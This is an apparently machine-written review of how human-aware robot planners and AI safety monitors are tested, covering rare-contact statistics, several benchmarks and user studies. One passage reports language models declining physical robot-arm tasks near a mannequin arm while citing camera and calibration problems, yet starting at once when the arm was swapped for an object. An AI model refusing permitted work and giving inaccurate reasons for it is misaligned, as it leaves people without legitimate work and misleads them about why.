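| Contacts observed | Runs needed to support a rate below 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 3,000 |
| 1 | about 4,750 |
| 2 | about 6,300 |
| 3 | about 7,750 |

The designer has to choose a row before starting, because adding runs after every contact would give an unsafe robot several chances to pass.

Even a robot that meets the target may fail the 3,000-run test. If its true rate is 1 in 2,000, it has only a 22% chance of finishing without a contact. For an 80% chance of passing, its rate has to be about 1 in 13,000. Comparing two robots takes even more runs. If one touches people on 2 runs in 1,000 and the other on 1 in 1,000, a test needs about 23,500 runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Counting a more frequent event, such as coming within 20 centimetres of a hand at speed, may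 be more practical for comparisons.

These figures assume that the runs are independent. If an arm always responds in the same way, playing one recording to it 3,000 times amounts to a single run. Using variations on a few recordings is not much better. The 2,155 episodes in Wang, Nguyen and colleagues' test came from only 19 videos, and one shopping street in Zurich accounted for 27 of their best robot's 159 failures. Testers should use as many different people and layouts as possible, and report the number of each along with the number of runs.

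A rate per run also needs to be converted into a rate per shift. If each run is one reach and a worker makes 1,000 reaches in a shift, a robot that just meets the target would touch them about once a shift. Whether this is acceptable depends on how hard the contact is. The confidence also applies only to the simulated people in the runs. If they always step aside, even far more than 3,000 runs would provide no evidence about how the robot performs around someone who doesn't.

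### Learned robot policies in *HRIBench*

Many recent robots have no separate planner or list of goals. A vision-language-action model, for example, is a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction directly into robot movements. Such a model may reflect people's goals only indirectly, so a designer has to test its behaviour to find out whether it responds to those goals.

*HRIBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 13 simulated tasks, with more than 650 episodes in total. The person in each task is an instructor who shows the robot what to do, for instance by pointing, a collaborator who works with it, as in a handover, or an intruder who interferes with its work. A language model wrote the scenarios and another model generated the person's movements from text. Of 2,000 generated interactions, 786 passed automatic and manual checks for problems such as a hand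 passing through an object.

The researchers tested two vision-language-action models, GR00T N1.5 and π0.5, and an older method called ACT, which learns to imitate demonstrations. They first trained all three further on 50 episodes of each task, then tested them on 10 others. The highest success rates were as follows:

| Person's role | Best success rate | Episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Instructor | 0.533 | 16 of 30 |
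| Collaborator | 0.500 | 35 of 70 |
| Intruder | 0.100 | 3 of 30 |

The episode counts are calculated from the published rates and the 10 test episodes per task. With so few episodes, the difference between instructors and collaborators could easily be chance. The drop with intruders is too large to be chance, although the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 26%. All three policies scored exactly 0.100 with intruders, so the more capable models had no visible advantage.

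With intruders, the policies frequently continued their original plan after the person had interfered, as fixed robots do. With instructors, the usual failures were misreading the signal or starting before the person had finished giving it. With collaborators, the robot often attempted the right action too early or too late.

Besides success, *HRIBench* measures effectiveness (including completion time and idle time), coordination (including response delay and whether steps happen in the right order) and safety (including collisions and recovery from interference). A robot can score very well on some of these measures while failing its task. With intruders, all three policies had a perfect score for the order of their steps, and each had its shortest response delay of any role. A robot that ignores the person and follows its plan will keep its steps in order. The combined safety score was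 more informative, falling from at least 0.98 in the other roles to between 0.72 and 0.74 with intruders.

The results don't show how much worse a policy performs when it lacks the person's goal. The main comparison has no oracle policy that receives the goal, and no runs of the same tasks without the person. A policy that failed a handover may have misjudged the person, or it may have been bad at gripping the object. The intruder also follows a fixed schedule regardless of what the robot does. This gives every policy the same test but, as with replay, the intruder never backs off.

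The simulator determines contact by how close the person's hand is to the robot or object, without modelling the forces in detail. Liu, Zhang and colleagues say that the benchmark should not be used to evaluate real-world safety. However, its simulated data did help train a physical robot. After training on 20 real demonstrations per task, a small arm running GR00T N1.5 succeeded in 3 of 30 trials. When it was trained on the simulated data first, it succeeded in 13 of 30, including 4 of the 10 trials with an intruder.

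ACT dates from 2023 and π0.5 from 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to the best robot policies of late 2026. A newer benchmark, *HARP-Bench* (2026), has 37 tasks in four groups (cueing, contribution, interruption and co-presence) and also scores both success and safety. A designer could test a policy on both it and *HRIBench* to see whether a weakness with intruders also appears in interruption tasks built by a different team.

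### Recognising collisions in *TouchSafeBench*

A robot could also have a separate monitor that checks the camera images and stops the arm when a collision seems likely. *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human–Robot Collaboration* (Wang, Xu and Huang, 2026) tested whether vision-language models, which answer questions about images, could serve as this monitor. Its benchmark, *TouchSafeBench*, contains 2,940 simulated episodes of a mobile robot with an arm sharing a home with a person.

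The models received three moments from each clip and performed one of two tasks. In the first, they classified the robot as currently safe, touching its surroundings or touching the person. In the second, they predicted whether either kind of collision would happen within about a second. Each task had 450 clips, 150 for each of the three answers.

The main score is Macro-F1. For each answer, precision is the share of times the model was right when it gave that answer, and recall is the share of the actual cases it found. F1 combines them so that a model can't score well on one alone:

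F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the average of the three F1 scores. On these clips, a model that always answered "safe" would be right 33% of the time but have a Macro-F1 of 17%, because it would score zero on both kinds of collision. Random guessing would give a Macro-F1 of about 33%.

GPT-5.5 scored highest at recognising the current state, with 56%, using ordinary colour images from all the cameras. Its F1 was 73% for contact with the person but only 43% for contact with the surroundings. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest at early warning, with 51%. A human expert who saw images from all the cameras scored 74% on recognition and 75% on early warning, so the clips contained a lot of evidence that the models didn't use. OpenAI and Google have since released newer models, which may do better.

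False alarms matter as much as missed collisions for a robot's efficiency. With all the camera views, GPT-5.5 warned of a collision in 74% of near misses, in which the robot and person came close but didn't touch, compared with 22% for the human expert. A robot that stopped at every warning would lose much of the benefit of planning a close but safe path around someone. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, a model trained for robotics, raised false alarms in only 6% of near misses when it had an overhead map of the movements, but with the same map its Macro-F1 for recognising the current state was 24%, worse than guessing.

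The equal split of clips also makes the task unlike real work, where collisions are rare. If one close pass in 1,000 ended in a collision, even the human expert's false-alarm rate would produce more than 200 needless warnings for each real one. The clips also don't show what would happen next, so the test can't measure whether a warning would come early enough to stop the robot.

The researchers repeated part of the test with real recordings of a mobile robot among walking people, to see whether the artificial images had caused the poor results. These recordings contain no collisions, so GPT-5.5 had to distinguish safe moments from ones in which the robot was within a metre of someone. It was right 52% of the time, about the same as guessing. Its distance estimates correlated only weakly with the measured distances (0.24), which suggests that the model did poorly because it has difficulty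 judging distance from images, whether real or simulated.

### When behaviour changes on the physical robot

A robot may behave differently in simulation and reality even when the task is nominally the same. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LEASH*, found an example with general-purpose language models that controlled a robot arm by choosing its actions from camera images. In one group of tasks the arm had to move a cleaver around a person's hand. In another it had to hand the person a knife. Three models attempted these tasks in both settings:

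| Model | Cleaver, safe successes in simulation | Knife, safe successes in simulation | Physical robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 16 of 18 | 14 of 18 | Declined both |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10 of 18 | 15 of 18 | Declined both |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 8 of 18 | 0 of 18 | Declined both |

The physical test had only one run per task for each model, but if the two GPT models had succeeded as often on the physical robot as in simulation, the chance of all four of their runs failing would have been about 0.2%. The evidence of a difference is weaker for Gemini 4 Argon, because it rarely completed the knife handover in simulation either. Claude Opus 5.5 also declined both physical tasks, but the researchers didn't test it in simulation.

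In the tests on the physical robot, a mannequin arm stood in for a person. When asked why they had declined, the models cited problems such as camera accuracy and calibration. But when Zhu and colleagues replaced the arm with a phone or a power strip and left the cameras unchanged, the same models started work at once. The researchers suspect that built-in safety rules make the models overcautious when a person appears to be present.

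Simulation overstated how much work these robots would do near a person, and it also overstated some of the danger. GPT-6.1 Sol took a harmful action in 8 of its 18 simulated cleaver runs but never moved the cleaver on the physical robot. A designer can check for such gaps by testing a few of the simulated scenes on the real arm, with a mannequin in place of a person, before running thousands of simulations. The test should count refusals separately from safe successes.

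## Testing robot arms with people at a shared workbench

People sharing a workbench with a robot arm can wait for it, step back from it or hurry to reach a part first. Researchers can measure these reactions in a study with people instead of assuming them, as they must in a simulation. Such studies are too small to show how often rare contacts between the arm and a person happen, so researchers normally give every arm the same safety system and compare speed, separation distance and people's opinions.

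### Designing the study

Each person should do the same task with every robot. People assemble things at very different speeds, as the jigsaw study showed, and this design compares each person with themselves. The drawback is that people improve with practice. If everyone works with the goal-blind arm first, and practice alone lets them finish 5% sooner the second time, the goal-inferring arm will appear to have saved that time.

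To prevent this, half the participants should start with one arm and half with the other. Tossing a coin for each person is less reliable in a small study. With 10 people, eight or more will get the same order 11% of the time, which would leave at least 60% of the practice effect in the result. For four robots, the orders ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB put each robot in every position once and directly after every other robot once. The number of participants must then be a multiple of four, so that equal numbers follow each order.

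Participants also shouldn't know which robot is running, because people who expect the new one to be better may rate it higher. In *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation*, Faroni, Beschi and Pedrocchi (2022) didn't tell their 10 participants which robot was running, and chose the order at random. People may still notice that one arm steers around them and the other doesn't. Neutral names, such as colours, at least avoid telling them which one the researchers built. Ideally, the person giving the instructions shouldn't know either.

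Besides the objective measures described earlier, the study needs a questionnaire. People should fill it in straight after working with each robot, before the next robot affects their memory. Choosing one main measure in advance also helps, because a study that compared two identical arms on 20 unrelated measures would have a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference at the usual 5% level.

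### How a weak baseline inflates the benefit

In an experiment by Faroni and colleagues, a robot arm hung upside down over a work area and placed 16 objects in boxes while a person assembled parts nearby. Each person worked once with each of two planners. The baseline always looked for the shortest path and did not account for the person. The human-aware planner also estimated how much the person's presence would slow the arm at the end of each movement, and chose the next object accordingly. With both planners, a safety controller slowed the arm according to the protective distance rules.

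| | Shortest path | Human-aware |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's time | 166 s | 135 s |
| Person's time | 115 s | 109 s |
| Average speed, as a share of planned speed | 78.8% | 91.2% |
| Average distance from the person | 0.96 m | 1.07 m |

The human-aware arm finished 31 seconds (19%) sooner, but it did not model the person's goals either. It assumed that the person would stay at their average position over the previous second, and it had no list of things they might reach for. The time saved therefore came from planning around where the person was.

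If a goal-inferring arm did the same job in 130 seconds, it would save 22% of the time taken by the shortest-path arm and 4% of the time taken by the better goal-blind arm. Only the 4% saving is evidence of the value of inferring goals.

With only 10 people, the study could not measure every difference precisely. Based on the published averages and standard deviations, and treating the two sets of times as independent, the difference in the robot's time is about 3.5 standard errors, which is strong evidence. The difference in distance is only about two standard errors, which is weaker evidence. The person's time could plausibly have been anywhere from 8 seconds longer to 20 seconds shorter with the human-aware arm, so the experiment doesn't establish whether the arm sped up or slowed down the person's own work.

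*Analyzing the Effects of Human-Aware Motion Planning on Close-Proximity Human-Robot Collaboration* (Lasota and Shah, 2015) also used a shortest-path arm as its baseline. When the arm adapted its movements to the person, participants finished the task 5.57% faster. Concurrent motion increased by 19.9%, the robot's idle time fell by 17.3% and the person's by 2.96%, and the distance between person and robot was 15.1% greater. Participants also felt safer and more comfortable with the adaptive arm, and were more satisfied with it as a teammate.

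These results are good evidence that an arm should take account of the person next to it. They are weaker evidence that it should infer that person's goals, because a well-designed goal-blind arm might have achieved some of the same gains. The size of the benefit also depends on the measure used. The drop in robot idle time was three times as large as the drop in completion time, which would be about 10 seconds on a three-minute task.

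Some studies use even weaker baselines. *Human-Aware Robotic Assistant for Collaborative Assembly* (Unhelkar et al., 2018) describes a robot that moves along a rail to deliver parts to a person assembling a car. It predicts where people will walk and plans when and where to move. One of the baselines copied the safety systems of today's factories, which stop the robot completely when someone enters the shared area. The researchers demonstrated the robot in a factory test environment at BMW but compared it with this baseline in simulation. Prediction improved both the safety and fluency measures.

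This comparison is sensible for a factory that already has such a safety system, because it shows what the factory would gain by replacing it. But it can't show how much of the gain depends on predicting where people are going, because the arm in the jigsaw study made no such predictions and also lost less time than a virtual cage.

A fair goal-blind baseline should plan around the person's position, and researchers need to tune it as carefully as they tune the goal-inferring robot. They can try several settings for each robot with a few pilot participants who don't take part in the main study, then keep the best one for each.

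### Why safety and speed often improve together

In the experiments by Faroni and colleagues and by Lasota and Shah, the arm that kept farther from people also got more done. An arm has to slow down near a person, and the delay can easily exceed the time added by the longer path usually needed to avoid them.

Faroni and colleagues put this trade-off directly into their planner. It multiplies the normal time for each part of a path by a delay factor:

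delay factor = planned speed toward the person ÷ speed the safety rules allow

The factor is never less than 1. If the arm would normally approach at 0.9 metres per second but the limit at that distance is 0.3, the factor is 3 and the movement takes three times as long. When the person's position is uncertain, the planner averages the factor over the places the person might be.

Suppose a short path takes 4 seconds when it is clear and 12 when the worker is beside it, while a long path takes 5.2 seconds and is always clear. If the worker is beside the short path on a share p of trips, that path takes 4 + 8p seconds on average, so the long path is faster on average when p is above 0.15.

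If p is 0.4, an arm that ignores the worker and always takes the short path averages 7.2 seconds. A goal-blind arm that has learned how often the worker is in the way always takes the long path, which takes 5.2 seconds. An arm given the worker's next destination can take the short path when it will be clear, and averages 4.48 seconds. About three-quarters of the improvement from 7.2 to 4.48 seconds comes from planning around the worker's usual position, and the rest comes from using the worker's goal.

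The simulations by Faroni and colleagues show the same effect. In 100 movements with a stationary person, the human-aware arm's paths were 30% longer than the baseline's but took 19% less time. It also succeeded in 98.5% of runs, compared with 90.1% for the baseline, whose failures included safety stops. When the researchers increased the safety margin from 0.2 to 0.5 metres, the time saving fell to 11%, but the gap in success rates widened, with 82.9% for the human-aware arm and 67.5% for the baseline.

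The arm benefits most from human-aware planning when it has alternatives. Such planning roughly halved its time when it could choose among 20 equally good end positions. An arm at the bins with only one part left to fetch has no alternative, so even with perfect knowledge of the worker's goal, it may only be able to wait.

It is less clear how much safer these arms are. Every arm had to obey its safety controller, and keeping an average distance of 1.07 metres instead of 0.96 doesn't establish that they would cause fewer injuries. The extra distance does mean the person depends less often on the controller working properly.

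### Predicting when a space will be free

An arm can gain more by predicting *when* a person will be in a given place. *Spatio-Temporal Avoidance of Predicted Occupancy in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Flowers, Faroni and colleagues, 2023) describes a planner that takes a predicted sequence of human poses and records when the body will occupy each point in the workspace. The arm can then slow down on the way to an occupied area and pass through once the person has left, instead of avoiding the area throughout the task.

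The researchers compared the new planner with three others. One bent the arm's path away from the person's predicted movement, another replanned around the person's current position, and the third tried to avoid everywhere the person would go. The tasks had people take an item from a shelf, move something across the table, or repeatedly open and close their outstretched arms in front of the robot. The version of the new planner that moved the arm as quickly as possible between waypoints took 47% less time on average than the others. The saving was 45% with live human movement and 44% with recorded movement on the same model of arm.

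This is probably close to the most that such a planner can save. In every task, the person's movement kept the robot from reaching its target without a delay, so there was always a delay to reduce. The delays were also long because the safety settings were based on the arm braking at only 0.1 metres per second squared. With someone standing still a metre away, the safety formula allows the arm to approach at about 0.43 metres per second. If the arm could brake ten times as hard, it could approach at 1.27 metres per second, and avoiding people would save less time.

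The planner also estimated movement times much more accurately. Its movements took 13% longer than estimated, while the estimates from two of the other planners were wrong by 646% and 876% because they did not include the delays people would cause. A supervisor could use the better estimates to choose the arm's next job, even if the arm moved no faster.

### Knowing the next task from a schedule

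As in the Lego study, an arm doesn't need to infer the person's next task if a schedule already specifies it. *Learning and planning for optimal synergistic human-robot coordination in manufacturing contexts* (Sandrini, Faroni and Pedrocchi, 2025) tested this on dismantling electronic waste. A person took apart a laptop and two remote controls while an arm tested a circuit board and sorted batteries.

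Some pairs of tasks interfere more than others. If the person reaches into the battery holder while the arm is collecting batteries, the arm has to slow down, but it may work at full speed while the person unscrews the laptop. The system learned these effects from 30 runs with random schedules. For each pair of tasks, it estimated how many times longer the robot's task takes while the person is doing theirs, and applied that factor to the time when the tasks overlap:

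robot's task time = normal time + overlap × (factor − 1)

For example, if a 10-second robot task overlaps with a human task for 6 seconds and the factor is 1.5, the robot task takes 10 + 6 × 0.5 = 13 seconds. The planner then looks for the schedule that finishes the whole job soonest.

Fifteen people aged 19 to 31 trained on the task and then completed five runs with each of four planners, in random order. One baseline planner ignored interference, and a stronger one never let the person and the arm do neighbouring tasks at the same time. The other two planners used the learned factors, one with the full calculation and one with a simplified version.

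| Planner | Average time | Share of distance readings under 0.4 m |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores interference | 181.2 s | 15.95% |
| Keeps neighbouring tasks apart | 173.5 s | 6.75% |
| Learned factors, simplified | 161.5 s | 0.90% |
| Learned factors, in full | 154.6 s | 0.85% |

Here too, the faster planners kept the arm farther from people. For the two learned planners, the recorded shares within 0.4 metres were about as large as the camera system's rate of false readings, so people may have been that close to the arm even less often.

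The table also shows how much a weak baseline can exaggerate a planner's benefit. The full planner saved 26.6 seconds compared with the planner that ignored interference, but only 18.9 seconds compared with the one that kept neighbouring tasks apart. Reporting only the first comparison would have made the benefit look 40% larger.

People were more satisfied with the two learned planners, and reported better fluency, fewer interruptions and less trouble with the arm being too close. But their safety ratings did not differ significantly between the four planners, and the median answer was that they felt safe with all of them. Sandrini and colleagues suggest that the underlying safety system was enough to reassure people whichever planner was running. A questionnaire about safety alone would not have shown the large difference in how close the arm came.

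None of the four planners estimated the person's goal from their movement. The experiment shows the value of knowing a person's next task and choosing the robot's task to suit it. An arm that had to infer the person's task might do so too late to use the information, or get it wrong. To measure how much this reduces the benefit, researchers could let people choose their own order of work and compare an arm that infers each choice with one that people inform by pressing a button. The second arm would be close to an oracle robot, although the time spent pressing the button should count against it.

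### Irregular movement and slow planning

Human-aware planning loses much of its advantage when people don't behave as the planner predicts. Faroni and colleagues found a time saving of 45% in the simulation with several end positions, but only 19% with people. The two tests differed in robot, layout and number of possible targets, so the gap has more than one cause, but the researchers consider the simulated person's behaviour a key one. That person stood still or moved exactly according to the planner's probabilities, while real participants sometimes walked right across the work area, which made their average position over the last second a poor guide to where they would be next.

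Many models that recognise a movement from past examples match what the person has done so far to a typical path, then use that path to predict the rest. Lasota (2019), in *Robust Human Motion Prediction for Safe and Efficient Human-Robot Interaction*, found that matching by distance alone causes large errors when the path overlaps itself or the person briefly stops. If a worker reaches over a bin, returns to the tray and reaches over the same bin again, the position of the hand fits two different moments in the task. If the hand pauses, its position may not show how much of the pause has passed. Lasota reduced these errors with a method that also considers timing and identifies stops, and this made predictions of people's movements more accurate.

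Planning time is the other limit. In the hardest task that Flowers and colleagues tested, their planner needed about 30 seconds to get within 15% of its best path. They recommend it only for predictable work, such as a repeated factory task, where the arm can plan in advance and switch to a faster planner if the person does something else. In simulations with about 20 tasks, the full scheduler from Sandrini and colleagues took between 192 and 240 seconds, and the simplified one took between 18 and 42. These times are acceptable for a schedule that workers will repeat all day, but far too slow for reacting to something unexpected, such as a worker dropping a screw.

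Tests with people, like simulated tests, should therefore include some irregular trials. For instance, researchers could ask people to stop halfway through a reach, at moments the robot can't anticipate. Researchers should also count planning time as part of the completion time whenever the arm has to plan during the work.

### People may feel safer when the arm doesn't move by itself

Huang, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Intention Tracking with Switching Trees for Real-Time Adaptation*, found a clear exception to the pattern in which more knowledge of the person makes an arm faster and more comfortable to work with. Ten people aligned four pairs of electrical connectors, and an arm provided the force to push each pair together. Each person worked with four versions of the arm, six times each:

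- The hand-guided arm moved only when the person pushed it, so it had no need to infer anything.
- The autonomous arm inferred which connector the person was aligning and pushed the connectors by itself. It couldn't correct a failed push.
- The tracking arm also inferred whether the person wanted to guide it by hand to fix a failure. If so, it stopped avoiding the person's hand and moved toward it.
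- The self-correcting arm did the same, but kept checking this inference as it approached and withdrew if the person's hand moved elsewhere.

| Arm | Time | Failed connections per trial | Person's physical work | Safety rating (out of 5) | Efficiency rating (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-guided | 64 s | 0 | 31.8 J | 4.3 | 2.0 |
| Autonomous | 103 s | 1.84 | – | 4.1 | 1.6 |
| Tracking | 171 s | 0 | 13.4 J | 3.4 | 2.9 |
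| Self-correcting | 167 s | 0 | 8.9 J | 3.7 | 2.7 |

The hand-guided arm was by far the fastest and had the highest safety rating. One participant said they felt relatively safe because "the robot wasn't moving on its own". Another felt less safe with an arm that sometimes avoided them and sometimes tried to cooperate.

The times don't show that goal inference slows robots down in general. The researchers limited the arm to 30% of its maximum speed, and it counted a connector as aligned only after the estimated probability stayed above 80% for two seconds. They also added small random errors to the autonomous pushes to create failures for people to fix. The hand-guided arm avoided these delays because the person did much of its work, and people rated it the most physically tiring. The autonomous arm's time is hard to compare with the others because it left nearly half the connections unfinished.

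The evidence on safety ratings is also limited. The hand-guided arm scored significantly higher than the tracking arm, but its 0.6-point lead over the self-correcting arm is only about 1.4 standard errors. The researchers balanced the order of the tracking and self-correcting arms but not of all four, so practice or tiredness could have affected the ratings. The hand-guided arm differed from the others both in who controlled its movement and in whether it inferred goals, so the study can't separate the effects of these two differences.

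Even so, a plausible reason for the tracking arm's low rating is that when it wrongly inferred that someone wanted to guide it, it moved toward them without being asked. One participant called this unsafe. In trials with such mistakes, people did an average of 20.5 joules of physical work with the tracking arm. They did 9.3 joules with the self-correcting arm, partly because they no longer had to fend off an arm that had misjudged what they wanted.

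An arm can also worry people when it guesses their goal correctly. Grushko, Vysocký and colleagues (2021), in *Improved Mutual Understanding for Human-Robot Collaboration*, point out that a worker may become anxious when an arm changes its path and approaches, because the worker doesn't know what it will do next. They propose devices that signal the planned movement through touch. A goal-blind arm that follows a fixed path is easier to anticipate, like the blind mobile robot described earlier, so people may rate it as safer in questionnaires. Researchers could check this by testing both arms with and without such a signal. If the signal closes the gap in safety ratings, people were probably uneasy because they didn't know the goal-inferring arm's next move, and the designer can fix that without giving up goal inference.

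## Testing mobile robots among walking people

Walking people can step aside for a mobile robot, as they do for each other, and the robot's designer has to decide how much to rely on this. A robot that expects no help may be unable to cross a crowded room, while one that leaves all the avoiding to people may cross it quickly and look efficient. The main experiments with walking people provide more evidence about who makes room for whom than about how much it helps a robot to know where people are going.

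### Why robots freeze

*Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) described the "freezing robot" problem. A planner predicts where each person nearby will walk, then searches for a path that stays clear of all of them. Once the surroundings are complicated enough, it classifies every path forward as unsafe. The robot then halts or makes needless detours, although a usable path typically exists.

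Trautman and Krause argued that a robot can freeze even if it knows exactly where everyone is about to walk, so reducing uncertainty would not be enough to prevent freezing. Other researchers had tried to prevent it with more accurate models of each walker, or by capping the uncertainty. They focused on uncertainty because the further ahead a robot plans, the larger the area in which each person might be, until these areas merge and fill the room.

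*Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) gives the example of people walking shoulder to shoulder. Suppose three people walk abreast toward a robot in a corridor 3 metres wide. Each person is 45 centimetres wide, with 50 centimetres between neighbours and about 33 between the outer two and the walls. The robot is 50 centimetres wide and must keep 20 centimetres clear on each side, so it needs a gap of 90 centimetres. Even if it forecasts the three straight paths perfectly, it finds no such gap and stops or retreats. But if two neighbours each moved 20 centimetres away from the other, the robot could pass between them.

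The forecast in this example is perfect only if the robot stays out of the way. When the robot advances, people change their paths, and a planner that treats those paths as fixed can't use the space people would make.

Trautman's general argument works the same way. It assumes a fixed area in which the robot knows every person's path, and it scores the robot's path by length plus a penalty for collisions, so lower is better. Each extra person takes up free space, which raises the best score the robot can get. Uncertainty raises it further by spreading each person over a larger area. This shows that the planner must fail in a dense enough crowd, but not how dense, so it doesn't predict what will happen in a room with two people. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) repeats the conclusion that perfect prediction of individuals doesn't prevent freezing.

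Designers can reduce freezing without relying on people to make room. The robot in *Frozone* (2020) predicts which pedestrians could trap it and steers away from the area they are about to close off. The method is meant for crowds of up to 1 person per square metre. According to the paper, freezing is hard to eliminate beyond a certain density unless people cooperate.

### A planner that expects cooperation

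Trautman considered programming the robot to assume that everyone will give way to whatever path it chooses. He rejected this because it would make the robot aggressive and possibly dangerous. His planner instead treats the robot as one more member of the crowd, in which everyone does some of the avoiding:

1. It generates many possible paths for the robot and for each person, based on their movements so far.
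2. It combines one path for each of them into a possible future for the whole group.
3. It gives each future a weight, which is lower if any two members of the group come close to each other.
4. The robot takes the first step of its own path in the future with the highest weight, then repeats the process with new observations.

To calculate the weight, the planner multiplies together one factor for every pair at every moment:

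factor = 1 − α × exp(−d² ÷ 2h²)

Here d is the distance between the two, h is the closest that pedestrians normally come to each other, and α sets how strongly the planner penalises closeness. With α = 0.99, the factor is 0.01 if the two are in the same place, 0.40 if they are h apart and 0.99 if they are 3h apart. A future in which the robot and a person both turn slightly can therefore get a high weight. Trautman also built a non-cooperative planner, which assumes that each person follows their most likely path and adjusts only the robot's path.

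The cooperative planner assumes that people will help avoid a collision by turning. If someone keeps walking straight at the robot, new observations gradually outweigh this assumption, and the robot goes around them.

### The dining hall trial

Trautman tested these planners at lunchtime in a dining hall at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech). A wheeled robot with a maximum speed of 0.3 metres per second had to travel 6 metres through an area between a buffet, a pizza station and a soda fountain. Overhead cameras tracked the diners, and the cooperative planners considered the five people the robot was most likely to hit.

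Trautman followed the robot and stopped it if it came within a metre of a person or a wall and neither side seemed to be avoiding the collision. A run that needed this emergency stop counted as unsafe. The trial produced 488 runs over about three months, including 85 in which a person drove the robot by remote control.

Two of the planners also considered several goals for each person. Trautman found the places where diners tended to linger, such as the food stations, and measured how often and how quickly people moved between them. The planner then gave more weight to the goals that best explained a person's movement so far.

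The non-cooperative planner did a larger share of its runs when the hall was busy than the other planners did, which made its overall record look worse. The last column of the table corrects for this by estimating how every planner would have done in the non-cooperative planner's mix of crowds, based on the thesis's counts of unsafe runs at each level of crowding.

| Planner | Goals considered per person | Runs | Unsafe | Unsafe, same mix of crowds |
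|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-cooperative | Several | 126 | 63% | 63% |
| Cooperative | One | 89 | 28% | 42% |
| Cooperative | Several | 108 | 19% | 32% |

The non-cooperative planner was unsafe more than three times as often as the cooperative planner with several goals, but only about twice as often after the correction. The corrected figures are rough because the cooperative planners had few runs in the densest crowds. The evidence that cooperation helped is still strong, because the cooperative planner with several goals had a lower rate of unsafe runs at every level of crowding except the lowest, where neither planner had any, and the two highest, where almost every run was unsafe.

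The non-cooperative planner was often unsafe because it tried to avoid the crowd by creeping along the walls, and the robot couldn't steer precisely enough to keep from hitting them. Some of its unsafe runs were therefore due to walls rather than people, but the thesis doesn't separate the two. In an open square, the same planner might have made longer detours and needed fewer emergency stops.

A simpler reactive planner failed in a different way. It kept the robot on a straight line and adjusted only its speed, choosing the fastest speed that kept the estimated chance of a collision below 30% over roughly the next half second. Above about 0.55 people per square metre, the robot hardly moved until the crowd thinned out. This planner didn't model people's goals, but it also couldn't steer, so its failure is weak evidence that the robot needed to know those goals.

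Times for completed runs made the non-cooperative planner look better than it was. The runs it completed were fairly quick, but they were mostly ones in which the crowd happened to leave an opening.

The thesis describes the cooperative planner with several goals as comparable to human drivers at densities near 1 person per square metre. The journal version, *Robot navigation in dense human crowds* (2015), lowers that density to nearly 0.8. The comparison can hold only for travel time, because the human drivers never needed an emergency stop, while the planner was unsafe in all five of its runs at the two highest levels of crowding.

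Trautman decided when to stop the robot and presumably knew which planner was running. His presence a few metres behind the robot may also have made people more careful. He tried to behave the same way on every run. The difference between the planners is probably too large for bias to explain all of it, but a new trial should use a monitor who doesn't know which planner is running.

### Five ways to predict two people

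The 2026 experiment by Stratton and colleagues seems to support the opposite conclusion. The robot version that didn't perceive people reached the most goals per second, and the team's output was higher with it than with the two versions that expected people to cooperate.

The two people building towers in each session had their blocks on opposite sides of the small room, so they kept crossing each other's path. The robot drove between their six tables, supposedly to monitor their progress, and its random list of stops made it cross the middle of the room every time. Trials lasted about three and a half minutes. Every pair worked with all five versions of the robot, in a balanced order, without being told how the versions differed.

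Forty of the 80 participants were at the University of Michigan, where the robot was a slim Stretch weighing 24.5 kilograms. The other 40 were in Toulouse, where it was a PR2 weighing 227 kilograms and about twice as wide. All versions used the same controller and differed in how they predicted people's movements:

| Version | Prediction | Average error, Michigan | Average error, Toulouse |
|---|---|---|---|
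| Blind | None | – | – |
| Static | People stay where they are | 1.44 m | 1.25 m |
| Constant velocity | People keep their current speed and direction | 1.15 m | 0.93 m |
| Human Scene Transformer | A neural network trained on recorded pedestrians predicts everyone's paths together | 1.20 m | 1.09 m |
| CoHAN | People and robot share the work of avoiding each other | 1.51 m | 0.95 m |

Stratton and colleagues classify the last two as cooperation-based, although the neural network has no explicit rule about cooperation and learns it only from training data. They expected these two to perform best, and expected lower prediction error to increase output and make people more comfortable.

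CoHAN had a lower team output than the blind robot but a higher one than the static version. But people took less direct paths around CoHAN than around any other version and found it more frustrating than the static one.

Lower prediction error was associated with slightly lower output for both the people and the team, but also with smoother walking by the people. It had no significant relationship with discomfort or perceived workload.

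The experiment's setup may have hurt the performance of the cooperation-based versions. CoHAN was slow to compute, so its controller updated 8 times a second, compared with 20 for the neural network and 50 for the others, though pilot tests suggested that CoHAN's rate was fast enough. The researchers also turned off CoHAN's usual ability to back away from people, an ability that could have helped in such a small room. The results are therefore better evidence about these two systems as tested than about cooperation models in general.

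### What average displacement error leaves out

The errors in the table are average displacement errors, the usual measure of how well a system predicts walking. The robot predicts a person's position at a series of future moments, here every 0.4 seconds for 4.8 seconds. The error is the average distance between the predicted and actual positions:

average displacement error = (sum of the distances at each moment) ÷ (number of moments)

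This treats mistakes in every direction as equally bad, but the robot's decision may depend on the direction. Suppose a person walking at 1 metre per second is 3 metres from where their path crosses the robot's. They will arrive in 3 seconds. The robot needs 4 seconds to get past that point, so it should wait.

Two forecasts put a person's speed at 0.6 and 1.4 metres per second, and both have an average displacement error of 1.04 metres. Under the first forecast, the person would arrive in 5 seconds, so the robot sets off and blocks their way. Under the second, they would arrive in about 2 seconds, so the robot correctly waits.

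Stratton and colleagues grouped predictions with almost the same average displacement error. Within each group, the errors in people's predicted speed and path directness varied widely, even in groups with low displacement error.

Prediction error also depends on how much people move. If someone stands at a table for five seconds, even the static version predicts their position almost perfectly. If they hurry across the room, every version is likely to make larger errors, but the person also reaches more goals. This could help explain why lower error went with lower output. If so, it would be wrong to conclude that better prediction makes a team slower, though the experiment gives no sign that it makes the team faster.

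A fairer test would score every predictor on the same recorded movements, then separately measure how a robot using each one performs around people. It should also count the errors that change the robot's decision, such as predicting that a person will pass behind the robot when they pass in front.

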